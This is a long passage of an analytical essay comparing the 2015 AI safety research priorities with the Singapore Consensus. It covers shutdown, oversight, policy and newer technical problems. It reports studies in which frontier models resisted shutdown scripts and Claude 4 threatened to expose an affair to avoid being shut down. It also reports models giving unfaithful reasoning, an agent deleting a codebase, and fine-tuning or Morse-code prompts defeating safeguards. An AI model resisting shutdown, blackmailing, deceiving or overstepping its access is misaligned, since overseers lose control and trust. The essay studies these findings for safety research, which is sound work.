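Victoria Krakovna and János Kramár, who helped draft the 2015 priorities, published another theorem in 2023. They assume that training settles how a system behaves in familiar situations, and that all sets of goals consistent with its training are equally likely. If the system meets a new situation, it might be able to shut down or choose among nine ways of carrying on indefinitely. For every set of goals that makes shutdown the best choice, swapping the rewards gives nine equally likely sets that don't, so shutdown would be the best choice at most about one time in ten. The result holds only if the system gives enough weight to the distant future, a factor that Russell and colleagues had wanted researchers to study.

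Thorstad objects to treating all these goals as equally likely. He writes that if a model has learned not to steal a garden snake, it is also unlikely to steal an albino one. This is a good objection to the theorem because current models apply what they have learned to new cases, though not perfectly.

However, his main target is a stronger claim than the one in the 2015 document. Russell and colleagues wrote only that avoiding shutdown "could become problematic" and that research on it looked useful. Avoiding shutdown can be a problem even when no lives are at risk, for example if an agent resists attempts to stop it from sending incorrect invoices.

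Thorstad also questions how much the remedies reduce an agent's performance. Cullen and colleagues (2026) trained simple agents to collect coins on a grid without favouring longer or shorter games, so that they would have no reason to prolong their own operation. The agents came close to the best possible scores for both neutrality and usefulness. Suppose, though, that an agent can collect one coin in a short game or nine in a long one. An ordinary agent chooses the long game and gets nine, while a neutral agent chooses each length half the time and averages five. The neutral agent's usefulness score is still perfect because the measure compares it only with the best result for each length. Cullen and colleagues acknowledge this difference.

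### Do current models resist shutdown?

Thorstad calls a 2026 study by Jeremy Schlatter and colleagues the most comprehensive test so far. They gave 13 leading models a list of maths problems, and each model had to run a command to get the next problem. Partway through, each model received a message that the next use of the command would start a script to shut the model down. The researchers counted a model as resisting if it still managed to answer later problems.

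The three most capable models, OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5 and xAI's Grok 4, resisted shutdown between 88% and 95% of the time. An instruction to comply with shutdown cut the rate to 0% for GPT-5 and 2% for o3, but only to 72% for Grok 4. Telling Grok 4 to comply even if this interrupted its task brought the rate to 67%. The rate fell to 2% only when the researchers gave shutdown priority over every other instruction.

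In 2025, Senthooran Rajamanoharan and Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind suggested that the models resisted because conflicting instructions confused them. The resistance disappeared when the researchers told three leading models that they could comply by continuing to call the command. It also disappeared when they explained that the purpose was to wipe the models and replace them with a more capable system. A model trying to preserve itself should have resisted more after hearing this, so confusion seems the better explanation for these results.

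Thorstad adds that Schlatter and colleagues studied one task with no serious harm at stake, and that the problem lay largely with Grok 4. That last point is true only after the extra instructions were added. Before that, o3 and GPT-5 resisted shutdown about nine times in ten. The DeepMind explanation also does not refute the 2015 argument, which never required a wish to survive. A model that bypasses a shutdown script because it is still working on its task is close to what Russell and colleagues described. In an emergency, an operator may not have time to find wording that makes the model comply.

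The results of a 2025 test by Lynch and colleagues are harder to explain by unclear instructions. The researchers gave Anthropic's Claude 4 fictional emails revealing that a supervisor planned to shut it down at 5 p.m. and was having an affair. The model threatened to expose the affair unless the supervisor cancelled the shutdown. Because the scenario was invented, the test shows that the model could behave this way but gives little evidence of how often it would in ordinary use. Bengio and colleagues treat experiments on shutdown resistance as early evidence about particular abilities, and don't claim that current systems could escape human control altogether.

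### Watching a system whatever its goals

By 2025 corrigibility had become a small item on the agenda. The Singapore Consensus first discusses off switches as an engineering problem. A system that runs on many computers is hard to stop all at once, and when a system driving a car is switched off, something else has to take over the steering. The Singapore Consensus deals separately with systems that might resist, and there it covers corrigibility in one paragraph, along with the theory of idealised agents. It gives more space to methods that could work even if a system has the wrong goals.

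One such method is scalable oversight, in which less capable systems oversee more capable ones. The overseer might get extra computing power, or two capable systems might debate while a weaker judge decides between them. Reading a model's written reasoning can also help. Developers could also build a chain in which a person checks a weak model, the weak model checks a stronger one, and the stronger one checks the strongest. If each of the three checks works 90% of the time and they fail independently, the chain works about 73% of the time. Song and colleagues want researchers to measure such probabilities for real systems.

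Bengio and colleagues keep scalable oversight in the 2026 edition but are more wary of it. They warn that a company could use the same techniques to build systems too capable for people to monitor reliably. They call it "safetywashing" when developers use safety to justify research that brings no net safety benefit.

Another approach is to use non-agentic systems, which don't pursue tasks of their own. The argument about shutdown doesn't apply to them, because there is no task for a shutdown to interrupt. Both Singapore documents include a proposal by Bengio and others for a "Scientist AI", which would estimate the probability that an agent's next action breaks a safety rule and block the action if it was too high. The 2025 edition also proposed training systems to have very little agency. In the corresponding passage, the 2026 edition recommends limiting what agents can affect, and mentions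 an agent that deleted a software company's entire codebase in July 2025.

### Off switches outside the model

The control section of the 2026 edition has no paragraph on corrigibility or off switches. The companion report covers shutdown under "interruptibility", which means that a system can't interfere with its off switch even if it has an incentive to. A corrigible system would have no such incentive. Bengio and colleagues tell developers to build the shutdown mechanism outside the agent's reasoning process. Huawei, for example, forbids agents on its HarmonyOS operating system from disabling the "back" key or the functions that close a program.

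A single off switch is often too crude. IBM proposes a "containment ladder", which starts by slowing an agent down and ends by shutting it off permanently. Google Cloud recommends grouping an agent's actions so that people can undo them together, since stopping an agent doesn't bring back files it has deleted.

Cloud companies also offer something like the containers proposed in 2015. Tencent Cloud runs each agent session on its own virtual machine (a simulated computer), and shuts the machine down and clears its memory when the session ends. The EU's AI Act requires that people overseeing a high-risk AI system be able to interrupt it with a "stop" button.

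Switches and containers outside the model don't rely on its goals, but someone still has to notice a problem and act. Bengio and colleagues recommend that monitoring run independently of the agent and not rely on the agent's own reports.

### The decline of decision theory

In 2015 Russell and colleagues hoped that a better theory of rational decisions would make very capable systems more predictable. Their short passage on the subject covers how to make decisions with limited computing power and how to reason about mathematical facts that nobody has worked out yet, such as the trillion-trillionth digit of π. The passage cites 12 of the paper's 85 references.

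It also covers decisions correlated with those of other agents. Suppose two copies of a program play a game in which each gets 3 points if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, it gets 5 and the other gets 0. Defecting scores higher whatever the other player does, so the usual advice is to defect. But identical copies in identical situations make the same choice, so the only possible results are 3 points each or 1 point each. Researchers still disagree about whether a rational program should therefore cooperate.

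Song and colleagues reduce decision theory to about a sentence on how idealised agents would approach moral and game-theoretic reasoning. The control section of the 2026 edition omits it. The closest passage elsewhere in that edition covers the more practical question of how to get deployed agents to cooperate safely. Decision theory also ranked low in O'Brien and colleagues' survey.

The most likely reason is that developers began training large networks instead of writing decision procedures by hand. According to both Singapore documents, scientists still largely don't know what coherent goals, if any, current systems have. A theory of agents with perfectly clear goals is hard to apply to them. But some of the old questions may become practical again now that companies run many copies of the same model at once.

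### Which requests researchers took up

Of the 2015 requests about control, the one for work on corrigibility has the clearest connection to later research. Russell helped to write both the priorities and the off-switch paper, which the Future of Life Institute helped to fund, and Kramár went on to work on the shutdown theorem. Soares and colleagues had already written their paper on corrigibility, but the agenda brought the problem to a much larger audience. Researchers also ran the experiments on simple systems that the agenda had suggested, and companies now build containers because they have AI agents that need them. The later agendas largely leave out decision theory.

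Researchers have met the central request, for a system with no incentive to resist correction, only in simple models. Developers rely instead on switches that the system can't reach. This is sensible while the switches are secure, but it becomes riskier as models get better at finding flaws in software. Bengio and colleagues acknowledge that their guidance for agents doesn't address those that work exactly as their engineers intended but competently pursue the wrong goal.

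## Economic, legal and social questions

Both agendas treat control mostly as a matter between a system and the people who operate it. The 2015 research priorities also cover AI's effects on everyone else, and place those questions before any computer science. The Singapore Consensus excludes policy research. This is the largest difference between the agendas, and it matters because some of the omitted questions determine whether anyone uses the safety methods that researchers invent.

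### What the 2015 priorities asked

On the economy, Russell and colleagues asked which jobs machines would take over first, how soon, and what this would do to pay, both in low-skilled work and for people who create things or handle information. They worried that automation would push incomes further towards a power law, in which a few people receive a very large share. In the simplest power law, the richest fraction *q* of people receive a share of

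*q*^(1 − 1/α)

of all income, where a lower α means more inequality. The top 1% receive 10% of income if α is 2, and about 22% if it is 1.5.

"Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence" also calls for studies of possible remedies, including apprenticeships, infrastructure projects, changes to taxes and the minimum wage, and a basic income. It distinguishes unemployment from leisure and notes that some groups have never needed to work, from ancient aristocrats to many citizens of Qatar today. Its research agenda includes the question of what determines whether such groups flourish.

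Russell and colleagues asked which legal framework would best deliver the safety benefits of self-driving cars and drone aircraft, and whether AI should come under existing internet law or have its own. Under machine ethics, they asked how a car should weigh a small chance of injuring someone against a near-certain and large material cost, and whether national standards should govern such trade-offs. Suppose a car can swerve and do $20,000 of damage, or stay in its lane with a 1 in 1,000 chance of killing a pedestrian. Swerving is worth the cost only if a life is valued at more than $20 million. The US Department of Transportation uses roughly $13 million when it assesses safety rules, so a car using that figure would stay in its lane.

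"Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence" asks whether autonomous weapons could comply with humanitarian law, whether autonomy could be defined precisely enough to ban them, and whether a ban could be enforced. Another question is how armies could keep specific people responsible for the weapons' actions if the weapons were lawful. Others are whether the weapons would make leaders more willing to fight, start wars by accident, or appeal to terrorists. The paper also asks how far a right to privacy should limit AI that can interpret camera footage, phone calls and emails.

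Russell and colleagues took no side on these questions but suggested criteria for comparing policies, including whether outsiders can verify compliance, whether the policy can be enforced, how much risk it removes and whether it stifles useful technology.

### Jobs

The 2015 research priorities cite *The Future of Employment* (2013), a study by Carl Frey and Michael Osborne of Oxford, in their question about the order in which jobs will be automated. Frey and Osborne worked with machine learning researchers to judge whether computers could do each of 70 occupations, then trained a statistical model to extend those judgements to 702. They concluded that 47% of American workers were in occupations at high risk of automation.

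Melanie Arntz, Terry Gregory and Ulrich Zierahn put the figure at 9% in a 2016 study for the OECD. They looked at the tasks individual workers do, because people with the same job title do different things. If 80 out of 100 bookkeepers spend half their time advising clients, a study of occupations may still count all 100 as at risk, while a study of tasks may count only the other 20. Both kinds of study estimate what machines could do, not what employers will do.

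Economists later measured effects that had already happened. Daron Acemoglu and Pascual Restrepo compared American regions and estimated in 2020 that one more industrial robot per thousand workers cut the share of people in work by 0.2 percentage points and wages by 0.42%. Language models then changed which workers seemed most exposed. Frey and Osborne had treated creative and social intelligence as obstacles to automation and found low-paid jobs most at risk. In *GPTs are GPTs* (2023), three OpenAI researchers and an economist estimated that language models could affect at least half the tasks of about 19% of American workers, with better-paid jobs generally more exposed.

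Evidence on how language models have affected employment is mixed. Erik Brynjolfsson and two colleagues at Stanford reported in August 2025 that employment of 22- to 25-year-olds in the American occupations most exposed to AI had fallen 13% relative to less exposed ones. The same year, Anders Humlum and Emilie Vestergaard found almost no effect on earnings or hours among 25,000 Danish workers in 11 exposed occupations. Both results may be right, since a survey of people with jobs leaves out those who weren't hired.

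Brynjolfsson and Osborne had both spoken in Puerto Rico, but they did this work within economics and employment research, which had their own data, journals and funding. Governments are still concerned about the subject. Teo listed jobs and skills among Singapore's main worries when she opened the 2026 meeting, and asked whether younger workers would still have opportunities.

### Liability for self-driving cars

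In March 2018 an Uber test car killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a road in Arizona. Prosecutors found no basis for charging Uber with a crime, but the safety driver, who had not been watching the road, pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023.

Britain has since gone furthest towards a different approach to liability. A 2018 act requires the insurer to pay the victim first and lets it then recover the money from whoever was at fault, so an injured cyclist doesn't have to prove a software defect. After a three-year review by the government's legal advisers, the Automated Vehicles Act 2024 made a company legally responsible for how its self-driving system drives, and protected the person in the driving seat from prosecution for the system's mistakes. The government plans to bring the act fully into force in 2027.

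The European Union chose a more general rule. Its revised product liability directive treats software as a product and covers products that reach the market after 9 December 2026. The European Commission gave up on a separate AI liability directive in 2025. The United States still leaves most liability questions to state law and juries. In August 2025 a Florida jury found Tesla one-third responsible for a fatal crash involving its driver-assistance system and awarded about $243 million against it. Congress has not created the Federal Robotics Commission that Calo proposed.

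Nobody has yet shown that self-driving cars halve road deaths, the scenario in the 2015 paper's joke. Researchers at Waymo, which runs driverless taxis, reported in 2025 that over 56.7 million miles its cars had 92% fewer crashes that injured pedestrians than human drivers would have had. But the US has about 1.26 road deaths per 100 million miles driven, so human drivers would have caused only about 0.7 deaths over that distance, too few to show a difference in deaths.

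Lawyers, legislators and insurers did nearly all of this work. Their answers don't transfer easily to general-purpose AI, because a car has one maker, one registered owner and one insurer, while an AI agent that orders the wrong goods may involve a model developer, a company that built the agent, a shop and a user. In September 2026, Tan Kiat How, a Singapore minister, said that questions about who authorised an agent's purchase, and who is responsible if it goes wrong, were becoming "requirements for commerce" (Lee, 2026, *Countries can find common ground on AI safeguards, incident reporting*).

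### Autonomous weapons

AI safety researchers were more involved in the debate over autonomous weapons. In July 2015 the Future of Life Institute published an open letter calling for a ban on offensive autonomous weapons beyond meaningful human control. Russell helped promote the letter and appeared in *Slaughterbots*, a 2017 film about small drones that hunt people.

Parties to the UN Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons set up a group of government experts on autonomous weapons, which first met in 2017. In 2019 it agreed on 11 guiding principles, including that people remain responsible for decisions to use such weapons. The convention works by consensus, so a single state can block a treaty. Supporters of a treaty therefore turned to the UN General Assembly, which voted 166 to 3 in December 2024 for further talks. In November 2025, 156 states voted for a resolution on the subject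 in an Assembly committee, and five, including the United States and Russia, voted against it. The UN Secretary-General had asked for a treaty by 2026, but none is in force.

Diplomats have made progress on the definition that Russell and colleagues asked for. Drafts in Geneva describe a weapon that can select and engage a target without a person intervening. The International Committee of the Red Cross proposed in 2021 to ban unpredictable autonomous weapons and those that target people, and to regulate the rest. Verifying compliance is much harder. A drone that needs a pilot's approval to fire may look identical to one that doesn't, and a software update can quickly remove the need for approval. By the 2015 criteria, a ban would remove a lot of risk if states obeyed it but would do poorly on verifiability.

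### What came back as technical research

Other fields did most of the research on all three subjects, and that research continued even when an AI safety agenda left the subjects out. The Singapore documents also restated several of the 2015 questions as ones an engineer or an experimenter could study.

| Question in 2015 | Technical form in Singapore |
|---|---|
| What will AI do to jobs and incomes? | Field tests and analysis of how people use AI |
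| How should a machine weigh competing values? | Ways to balance the preferences of people who disagree |
| Which law should apply to AI? | Training and specifying systems to respect existing law |
| Will terrorists use autonomous weapons? | Simulations of whether general-purpose vision models make drones easier to misuse (2026 only) |
| How much surveillance is acceptable? | Ways to monitor AI use while preserving privacy |
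| Can outsiders verify compliance with a policy? | Hardware that can prove how a company or country uses its chips |

*The Singapore Consensus* proposes field tests, which study AI's effects on people outside the laboratory, covering work, inequality, mental health, market concentration, polarisation and education. For example, Bengio and colleagues cite researchers who analysed posts on a ChatGPT discussion forum and saw talk of attachment and emotional dependence rise sharply nearly six months before mainstream journalists reported it. They also cite a survey in which 1.2 million children across 11 countries said that someone had turned their images into sexually explicit deepfakes in the past year. Even so, they call the assessment of AI's effects on society "greatly under-emphasized in current research".

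These tests cover only part of the old question, because how governments should respond to job losses is out of scope. They also leave out people who don't use the product. Bengio and colleagues note that an estimated 6.8 billion people don't use generative AI, but a fall in wages can still affect them.

The 2015 research priorities covered what the law should say about machines, while the Singapore Consensus covered legal alignment, or how to make machines obey the law. The second question is easier for an international group because the group can take each country's law as given. But legal alignment gives no guidance where the law is silent or where two countries' laws conflict, such as when one requires a chatbot to remove a political statement and another protects it.

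The 2025 Singapore Consensus also treats conflicting preferences more cautiously than the 2015 research priorities. It suggests combining social choice theory with methods for pursuing several objectives at once. A developer using the second approach might look for chatbot answers that can't be made better for one group of users without making them worse for another. This narrows the options but doesn't pick one. If one answer satisfies 90% of group A and 50% of group B, and another satisfies 70% of each, neither is better for both groups, and someone has to decide whether equality is worth the loss to group A.

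In the 2026 edition, Bengio and colleagues still use voting as a model but now also warn about "pluralism washing", in which technical methods for representing many views distract from bias and unequal power. For example, a company could hold a fair vote on its chatbot's tone while deciding alone which countries get access to it. The warning resembles Lazar and Nelson's earlier sociotechnical criticism of the whole field.

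### Why societal resilience became a fourth pillar

The 2025 edition briefly covered societal resilience, calling for research on how to protect economic, biological and information infrastructure and how institutions should adapt as AI systems begin to act as autonomous entities. Bengio and colleagues made societal resilience a fourth pillar because misuse and malfunctions had kept growing despite efforts to prevent them. They expect frontier AI to cause some incidents even with safeguards in place.

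Open-weight models strengthen the case for defences outside the model, because those are all that remain if prevention fails. A developer can withdraw or correct a model that runs on its own computers, but can't recall copies that people have downloaded.

Bengio and colleagues report that new models had abruptly raised the number of real vulnerabilities found in some critical software by over 1,000%, or more than elevenfold. Suppose a team used to receive 20 reports a month and could fix 25. At 220 reports a month, its backlog grows by 195 every month, and an attacker with a similar model could exploit any unfixed flaw. Finding more flaws would make things worse if nobody could fix them. Bengio and colleagues therefore ask for AI tools that favour defenders and for technology that deploys patches quickly, including in critical infrastructure.

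For biology, the Singapore Consensus calls for screening further up the supply chain, such as in commercial DNA synthesis. Companies that make DNA to order can compare each order with the sequences of dangerous pathogens and check who is buying. This protects against attackers regardless of which AI model advised them. The document calls for global screening because a customer refused by one company can try another in a different country.

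On incident response, the Singapore Consensus calls for companies and governments to prepare for biological, chemical, cyber and deepfake threats, agree on how to report incidents, and help institutions recover. It also calls for educating the public about scams and propaganda. Much of this work needs administrators more than scientists, and the paper describes resilience as an interdisciplinary effort.

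AI agents need infrastructure of their own. Websites should be able to tell whose agent is visiting, much as a number plate connects a car to its owner. Bengio and colleagues see the most agreement on using digital identity credentials for this. However, some popular agents ignore the files in which websites state what automated visitors may do. Common protocols for agents to communicate and pay each other are also emerging. Tools for detecting and repairing harm are less mature and mostly work inside a single company's system.

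The Singapore Consensus also calls for reputation systems, contracts and mediation for agents, and for markets to be redesigned to include them. It warns that competition from AI could gradually reduce people's economic and cultural influence, even if no single agent does anything dramatic. Although the document excludes policy research at the start, its section on resilience includes a good deal of it.

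### Singapore's proposal for sharing incident reports

Both editions describe incident reporting as an area of mutual interest, again with aviation as the model. Incident reporting also resembles the agreed procedures that Bucknall and colleagues had rated least risky for rivals to share.

On 28 October 2026, Singapore's prime minister, Lawrence Wong, proposed an international pilot for reporting AI incidents. He was speaking at a virtual meeting of the European Commission and 22 countries, hosted by Norway and Finland. AsiaOne's *PM Wong proposes international AI incident-reporting pilot to strengthen frontier AI safety* (2026) reports his argument that people learn about the safety of frontier models from the developers, although businesses and governments that use the models also see serious failures and near misses. Existing rules may not require anyone to report these if no harm results.

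Countries that joined would first agree on categories of incident and what information to share, then look for secure ways to collect and exchange it. They would consider a wider framework only after testing what worked. Pooling this information helps most with rare events. If a certain kind of failure occurs once every ten years in each of 22 countries, the group would have about two cases a year to learn from.

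EconoTimes' *Wong Proposes Voluntary Pilot to Share Cross-Border AI Incident Reports* (2026) adds that participation would be voluntary and that exchanges would respect security and commercial secrets. These conditions make it easier to join, but they also let participants withhold the most instructive cases. Norway and Finland promised further talks among experts but gave no timetable, and they did not say that anyone had accepted the pilot.

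Neither AsiaOne nor EconoTimes connects the proposal with the Singapore Consensus. The closest link is in the *Summary of the Asia Tech x Singapore (ATxSG) Government-to-Government Roundtable* from Singapore's digital ministry (MDDI). Officials at that meeting acknowledged the Consensus as an important document for future discussions, and separately discussed incident reporting as a practical next step. This shows that the same people were discussing both ideas, but not that one led to the other.

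The proposal also has more immediate explanations. According to EconoTimes, it came after a 21 September call for control of frontier AI, endorsed by Wong, which asked governments to share reports of serious incidents. *AI may need aviation-style safety regulations to gain trust* (Lee, 2026) reports that Josephine Teo had herself drawn the aviation comparison that month. Security officials were also applying pressure. At a closed meeting in October, countries asked Anthropic and OpenAI for faster reports when attackers use AI, according to *Singapore International Cyber Week* (Ng, 2026). The Consensus may have helped make the idea familiar in Singapore, but the public record doesn't establish that it led to the proposal.

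### Was it right to exclude policy?

The argument for a narrow scope is that rivals can agree on how to test a model even when they can't agree on how to regulate it. A fifth of the 2025 contributors worked for governments, whereas nobody on the Puerto Rico programme did. A professor can add a question about banning autonomous weapons to a list without consulting anyone, but an official whose government opposes a ban might have to withdraw from the document. The UN votes on these weapons give some idea of how a drafting session about them would have gone.

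Tan made a similar argument about governments, without mentioning the Consensus. He said the point was "not to make every country regulate AI in the same way", but to find common ground on evaluations, safeguards, incident reporting and communication. Although the Consensus excluded policy, its host, Singapore, still pursued policy elsewhere. *Singapore proposes a UN framework convention on AI safety* (Garekar, 2026) reports that in September 2026 Singapore's foreign minister argued that it was too late to ask for a pause and called for institutions that could set safeguards and standards.

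In the conclusion of the Singapore Consensus, Bengio and colleagues write that technical solutions alone will be "far from sufficient", and doubt that scientific progress is the main bottleneck. They point again to developers' weak incentives to use methods that already exist. On child sexual abuse material, they say the science is comparatively mature and the obstacle is getting companies to adopt it.

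An agenda restricted to technical research can't recommend a legal solution, even if it would be quicker and cheaper than a technical one. Suppose a safeguard costs a developer $2 million and prevents $10 million of expected harm, of which only 10% would fall on the developer. Installing the safeguard would save the developer only $1 million, so the developer doesn't install it. Engineers could solve this by getting the cost below $1 million. A liability rule that made the developer pay for 30% of the harm would also solve it, without any change to the safeguard.

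The need for agreement doesn't fully justify the exclusion either, because a list can include a policy question without answering it, as the 2015 list did. People who disagree about liability could still have endorsed research on which liability rules lead developers to install safeguards. Questions about weapons or income tax would probably have reduced support for the Singapore Consensus, but questions about incentives to adopt safety measures would not necessarily have done so. Bengio and colleagues came close to accepting this when they asked for research into why organisations fail to apply safeguards they already have.

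## Problems that entered the agenda after 2015

The Singapore Consensus drops most of the policy questions in the 2015 research priorities but adds technical problems that the earlier document barely mentions. Five of these take up much of the text: testing models for dangerous capabilities, finding out what happens inside a model, checking whether its written reasoning is faithful, protecting models that anyone can download, and tracing models and the content they produce.

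The closest passages in the 2015 priorities are short. Russell and colleagues asked for secure test-beds for AI systems "at a variety of capability levels", thought cyberattackers would probably use AI, and wanted to know how the concepts a machine learns would carry over to new situations. They noted that researchers had done little work on that last subject.

### The lists in between

In June 2016, 17 months after the Puerto Rico meeting, Dario Amodei and five colleagues from Google, OpenAI, Stanford and Berkeley published *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (2016). One of the five was Jacob Steinhardt, who had been in Puerto Rico. The paper is about accidents, in which a designer has one thing in mind and the system does something else that is harmful. It uses a cleaning robot to illustrate five problems:

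- avoiding side effects, such as knocking over a vase;
- avoiding reward hacking;
- scalable oversight, for when people can't check everything the robot does;
- safe exploration, so that the robot doesn't try out a wet mop on an electrical socket;
- robustness to change, as when a robot trained in an office starts work in a factory.

*Concrete Problems in AI Safety, Revisited* (2024) describes Amodei and colleagues' list as a selection from a survey of 170 papers. Unlike the Puerto Rico drafters, Amodei and colleagues explained their choice. They chose problems that were "ready for experimentation today" and relevant to the most advanced systems. Their paper became a standard reference, and *Understanding and Avoiding AI Failures* (2021) calls it a landmark. But it has no heading for any of the five problems the Singapore drafters later added.

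Later lists came closer. In 2018 Pedro Ortega and Vishal Maini of DeepMind divided the field into specification, robustness and assurance. *Open Questions in Creating Safe Open-ended AI* (2020) explains that assurance includes whether people can interpret how a system makes decisions. In 2021 Dan Hendrycks, Steinhardt and two colleagues listed robustness, monitoring, alignment and "systemic safety", which covers the setting a system works in. *The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants* (2024) notes that this list widened the scope of safety beyond that of 2016. In 2024 Usman Anwar and colleagues set out 18 challenges specific to large language models. The Singapore drafters used the 2021 and 2024 lists as starting material.

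### Testing for dangerous capabilities

A dangerous-capability evaluation tests whether a model can do something harmful, such as break into a computer network or help someone make a pathogen. Evaluators also study a model's propensities, meaning how likely it is to use such abilities.

These tests were well established before the Singapore meeting. Before OpenAI released GPT-4 in March 2023, an outside group tested whether the model could copy itself and acquire resources. In May 2023, Toby Shevlane and colleagues proposed a general scheme for evaluating extreme risks. By the end of that year, OpenAI had a written policy tying its release decisions to test results. In 2024, Mary Phuong and colleagues at Google DeepMind tested Gemini models for skills such as persuasion and hacking.

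Tests can reveal a model's abilities but can rarely rule one out. *The Singapore Consensus* cites a model that provided bomb-making instructions when asked in Morse code, a flaw people discovered only after its release. A model that gives harmful answers to 0.3% of prompts would still get through 1,000 test prompts without a harmful answer about one time in 20, since 0.997 to the power of 1,000 is about 5%. If users sent a million similar requests a day, that model would give about 3,000 harmful answers a day. Users also send requests that no tester thought of.

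### A trial of AI help in the laboratory

A model that can answer hard questions about viruses might not help an amateur work with one. An uplift study tests whether it would by comparing people who have access to an AI system with people who don't. The Singapore Consensus recommended such studies for judging the risk of misuse, but most of those published by then had tested planning on paper.

Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, describe the largest public trial in a real laboratory. They recruited 153 people with little laboratory experience, mostly undergraduates, and randomly split them into two groups. One group of 76 could use the internet but no language models. The other 77 could also use the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without the filters that normally block dangerous requests.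 Both groups first had four hours of training in using language models.

The participants then worked alone for up to 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks in the summer of 2025. Their five tasks together resembled the process of making a virus from its genetic sequence. The three core tasks were growing cells, assembling DNA and producing a virus of a type that laboratories commonly use to carry genes. The researchers gave the participants goals but no instructions, and the participants had to pick the right materials from a stock list that included irrelevant ones. Assessors judged the results without knowing who had used AI.

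| Outcome | With AI | Internet only | P value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Completed all three core tasks | 4 of 77 (5.2%) | 5 of 76 (6.6%) | 0.759 |
| Grew cells successfully | 68.8% | 55.3% | 0.059 |
| Grew cells successfully, among people who attended at least 35 sessions | 79.7% | 62.5% | 0.025 |

The top row shows the main result, which Hong and colleagues specified in advance. There is no sign that AI helped people finish the whole sequence. The bottom row suggests that AI helped with one task, but it leaves out people who dropped out or missed sessions, so the two groups are no longer strictly randomized.

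The trial could have detected only a large effect because so few people finished. With five successes in the internet group, the AI group would have needed 13 to pass the usual 5% threshold for significance, so AI could have doubled the success rate without producing a significant result.

Hong and colleagues therefore looked for signs of partial progress. People with AI were ahead at 21 of the 22 steps tracked, and they succeeded at growing cells about six days sooner. Using a statistical model that pooled all five tasks, the researchers estimated that AI made success on a typical task 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62. They devised this analysis after seeing the low completion rates, so it is weaker evidence than the main result, but it does make a very large benefit unlikely.

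Participants' activity records help explain the modest effect. The models gave usable step-by-step instructions for growing cells, but often produced wrong DNA sequences and recommended the wrong materials. Both groups named YouTube as their most helpful resource, probably because hand movements are easier to copy from a video than from text.

*LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026) reports that language models raised novices' accuracy on computer-based tests from about 5% to over 17%. (The paper's headline figure, 4.16 times, is an odds ratio, so it slightly overstates the increase in accuracy.) Someone who saw only these results would have expected a much clearer effect in the laboratory.

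The trial provides little evidence about groups with expert members, people with more than eight weeks, or the much stronger models of late 2026. In the 2026 edition, Bengio and colleagues cite it as an example of an uplift study, but also report that several developers can no longer rule out a "high" risk of biological misuse. The trial's result is compatible with the developers' reports, which mean only that their tests can't rule out the risk, not that anyone has measured it.

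### Looking inside a model

A language model turns text into long lists of numbers, combines them with billions of parameters, and turns the result back into text. Engineers can read every number but usually can't tell what the numbers stand for, and interpretability researchers try to find out.

Research on the inner workings of neural networks was old enough to have been on the 2015 list. In 2013 Matthew Zeiler and Rob Fergus of New York University had shown which patterns in a photograph activated the inner layers of an image classifier. Work on language models came later. In May 2024 Anthropic researchers found a pattern of activity in a Claude model that appeared when a text was about the Golden Gate Bridge. When they strengthened the pattern, the model brought the bridge into unrelated conversations. This showed that the pattern influenced what the model wrote and didn't merely occur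 alongside it.

In March 2025, a month before the Singapore meeting, Samuel Marks and colleagues at Anthropic reported a test closer to what a safety inspector would need. They trained a model to pursue a hidden objective and asked four teams to discover it. Three teams succeeded. The fourth could talk to the model but couldn't examine its inner workings or its training data. The successful teams had access to both, so the test doesn't show that interpretability alone would have been enough.

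### Checking a model's written reasoning

Many models now write out their reasoning, called a chain of thought, before they answer. An overseer can read it for signs of trouble, such as a plan to cheat on a test. This works only if the reasoning is faithful, meaning it reflects how the model reached its answer.

In 2023 Miles Turpin and colleagues showed that the reasoning a language model writes out often doesn't reflect how it reached its answer. They gave models multiple-choice examples in which the correct answer was always the same letter. The models then tended to choose that letter for new questions, even when it was wrong, and gave a plausible argument for it that didn't mention the pattern. In 2025 Anthropic researchers slipped hints into questions and found that Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint in only about a quarter of the cases in which it had used one.

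Reading a model's reasoning can still work for difficult tasks, because the model may need to write down intermediate steps, much as most people need paper for long division. In *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2025), Korbak, Balesni and colleagues, including Bengio, called this a promising but fragile opportunity and urged developers to consider how their design choices affect monitorability.

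### Protecting models that anyone can download

A company that runs a model on its own computers can filter requests, watch for misuse and ban users. It can't do this when people download an open-weight model and run it on their own computers, so any lasting safeguard for such a model has to be in its parameters.

Researchers were arguing about this by 2019, when OpenAI held back the largest version of GPT-2 for nine months because it feared misuse. In 2023 Xiangyu Qi and colleagues showed that safety training was fragile. They undid the safeguards of OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo by training it further on ten harmful examples, which cost less than $0.20. They also broke the safeguards of Llama 2, an open-weight model from Meta.

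Developers can try to remove dangerous knowledge from a model's training data, or to suppress it after training, which is called "unlearning". *The Singapore Consensus* adds the idea of teaching models harmless but false information about dangerous subjects. All three methods could make a model less useful to legitimate scientists, and none prevents a determined user from training the knowledge back in.

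The Singapore Consensus also raises a concern about closed models. A rival can collect a closed model's answers and train another model to imitate them, a technique called distillation. The new model gains some of the original's abilities, but the original's developer can't monitor it.

### Tracing models and what they produce

If someone uses AI to fake a politician's speech, investigators want to be able to tell that it is fake and which model made it. One method labels a file with its origin. A group of technology and media companies began work on a common standard for such labels in 2021. Because labels are easy to remove, researchers also hide signals in the content itself.

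John Kirchenbauer and colleagues published an influential method for text in 2023. Before a model writes each word, a secret rule uses the previous word to divide the vocabulary into a "green" part and a "red" part, and the model becomes slightly more likely to choose a green word. Readers don't notice, but anyone who knows the rule can count the green words. If the two parts are equal in size, a person writing *T* words will use about *T*/2 green ones by chance. The detector calculates how far the actual number *g* is above that:

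*z* = (*g* − *T*/2) / √(*T*/4).

For 130 green words out of 200, *z* is about 4.2. Chance alone would produce such a high count less than once in 50,000 texts.

The signal weakens if somebody rewrites the text, and the user of an open-weight model can switch it off. *The Singapore Consensus* compares such methods to fingerprints, which help the police even though criminals can avoid leaving them. In the 2026 edition, Bengio and colleagues write that the largest barrier has shifted from the technique to getting companies to agree on standards and build them into their products.

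### A record of existing priorities

Researchers were working on all five problems before the Singapore meeting.

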